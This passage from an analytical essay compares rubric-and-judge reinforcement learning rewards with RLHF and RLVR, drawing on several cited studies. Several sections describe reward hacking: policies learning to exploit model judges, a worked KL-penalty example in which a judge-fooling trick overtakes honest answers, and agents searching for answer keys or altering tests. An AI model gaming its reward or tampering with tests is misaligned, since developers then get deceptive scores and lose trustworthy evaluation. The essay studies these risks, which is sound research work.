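The limit returns when the work goes beyond what the rubric's author foresaw. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* describes the original difficulty as "Evaluating consequences is hard". The strategy it describes already allowed AI systems to help people with the evaluation, so using model judges is a version of the plan that critics doubted. Like a human rater, a model judge reads a research plan without seeing the experiment's result.

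The usual defence of RLHF is that judging is easier than doing. This applies to model judges too, and Millidge expects it to hold for a while. But he sees an imbalance that grows with training. The policy can get as much feedback from the reward model as its developers can afford, while the reward model learns what people want only from a limited supply of human labels.

Plesner and colleagues cite a proof by Florian Dorner and others that a judge no stronger than the system it grades cannot reduce the number of correct labels evaluators need by more than half. A team that needed 1,000 expert labels to measure a model's performance would still need at least 500. The proof concerns evaluation and does not directly predict what happens in training. The decline of the policy judged by its own starting model is consistent with such a limit, but it could have another cause.

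**The reward carries particular raters' tastes.** This criticism also changes form, because the tastes now enter through both the rubric and the judge. Physicians write some rubrics and language models write others, sometimes from the same kind of data that RLHF uses. Xu, Liu and colleagues use preference feedback to train both the model that writes the rubric and the judge that applies it (*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*). Even with identical rubrics, Liu, Harrington and colleagues got noticeably different policies from different judges, and they describe rubric scoring as converting "a fuzzy preference target into a scalar reward".

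A general-purpose chatbot used as a judge has usually gone through preference training, so its scores may reflect the opinions of raters another company hired, even if the developer using it hires none. The developer may not know who those raters were or what instructions they had. With RLHF, a laboratory could at least survey its own raters, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

Relying on a few judges could also make the preferences used to train models more uniform. When dozens of people rate answers, some of their quirks cancel out. Gunjal and colleagues, Mahmoud and colleagues, and Yang, Guo and colleagues all used GPT-4o-mini as a training judge. If it favours a certain tone, that preference could affect the policies in all three studies, and nothing would average it out.

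A written rubric makes some of these choices easier to challenge. A patients' group could object to a criterion that rewards technical terms, and the developer could quickly change it. But a rubric with one fixed set of weights still combines the preferences of people who disagree, so it doesn't solve RLHF's problem of averaging them.

### Is the problem now worse?

Some recent training practices could make the problems worse than they were under RLHF. Developers often train for longer, and many have weakened or removed the KL penalty. Plesner and colleagues, for example, log a KL coefficient of 0.1 but do not use it in the training objective.

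The mathematics shows what the penalty can do. For the RLHF objective, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the size of the penalty. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.8 and a trick that fools the judge earns 1, and that the starting model is 10,000 times as likely to write the honest answer. With $\beta = 0.04$, the trick's relative probability rises by a factor of $e^{0.2/0.04}$, or about 148, so it remains rare. With $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and the trick becomes about 48,500 times as likely as the honest answer. With no penalty at all, nothing in the objective stops the policy from writing the trick every time.

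A strong KL penalty holds back rare but excellent answers as well as tricks, because it does not depend on the quality of the answer. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty worked much like early stopping. Removing it therefore lets the model change faster, but does not necessarily lower the best result a careful developer could reach. GRPO complicates the comparison further because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes their scale.

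Some developers of rubric methods have kept the penalty. Wang and colleagues include it in their description of rubric training, but their policies still learned to exploit the judge in most settings. The 14-billion-parameter judge that Liu, Yu and colleagues tested also failed with a penalty in place.

Another reason to expect worse results, according to Millidge, is that newer systems can act in more ways. A chatbot can only write an answer, but an agent with a computer can also search for the answer key or alter the test, and more training gives it more opportunities to find such ways to cheat. This also applies to tasks checked by a program, so it supports concern about reinforcement learning in general more than the claim that rubrics are worse than RLHF.

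To show that rubric rewards are worse, researchers would have to train one copy of a policy with a reward model and another with a rubric judge, let both move equally far from the starting point, and ask people to compare the results. Comparing step counts from different papers is not a substitute. Current evidence supports a narrower warning that developers who train longer with a weaker penalty depend more on the quality of the judge and on noticing when to stop.

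### What "extending RLVR" means

Gunjal and colleagues say that their method "extends RLVR beyond verifiable domains". The method extends RLVR's training procedure but not its verifiable rewards, because a language-model judge assigns the rewards instead of a program.

The name matters because RLVR's reputation depends on its checks. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, credits RLVR with eliminating "the subjectivity and data-collection cost of RLHF". Rubric rewards keep much of the cost saving, since models can write and apply the criteria. But they don't eliminate subjectivity, and a reader who sees the phrase "extending RLVR" could easily assume that they do.

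Some uses of the term RLVR stretch it further than others. Su and colleagues' judge compares an answer with a known one, so the standard of correctness is still outside the judge. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes its algorithm as a step towards applying RLVR to "non-verifiable tasks", where no such standard exists. A Scale AI web page describes Gunjal and colleagues' method as extending RLHF. That may be a mistake, but it describes the method about as well as the official description does.

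Those who use the phrase have a serious defence. Gunjal and colleagues present rubrics as a middle ground between binary correctness and preference rankings, with each criterion giving the judge something definite to look for. They argue that ordinary preference models tend to learn superficial features such as length, and that rubrics keep the reward closer to what experts intended. Wolfe says the aim is to preserve the scalability and reliability of RLVR in areas where its checks don't work.

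A judge using a rubric can also catch errors that a program's check misses. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions. A program that checks only the final answer would reward a solution whose two errors cancelled out. The survey concludes that rubrics complement verifiable rewards instead of merely replacing them.

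Calling rubrics a middle ground fits their mixture of facts and preferences, but it doesn't mean that every criterion is halfway between a program and a reward model in reliability. Gunjal and colleagues themselves list closer agreement with human preferences as one of their method's successes.

Plesner and colleagues use the term "semi-verifiable" and acknowledge that rubrics let developers reward preferences and style alongside correctness. That is a better name for the mixture, but readers still can't tell from it which parts of a given rubric can be verified.
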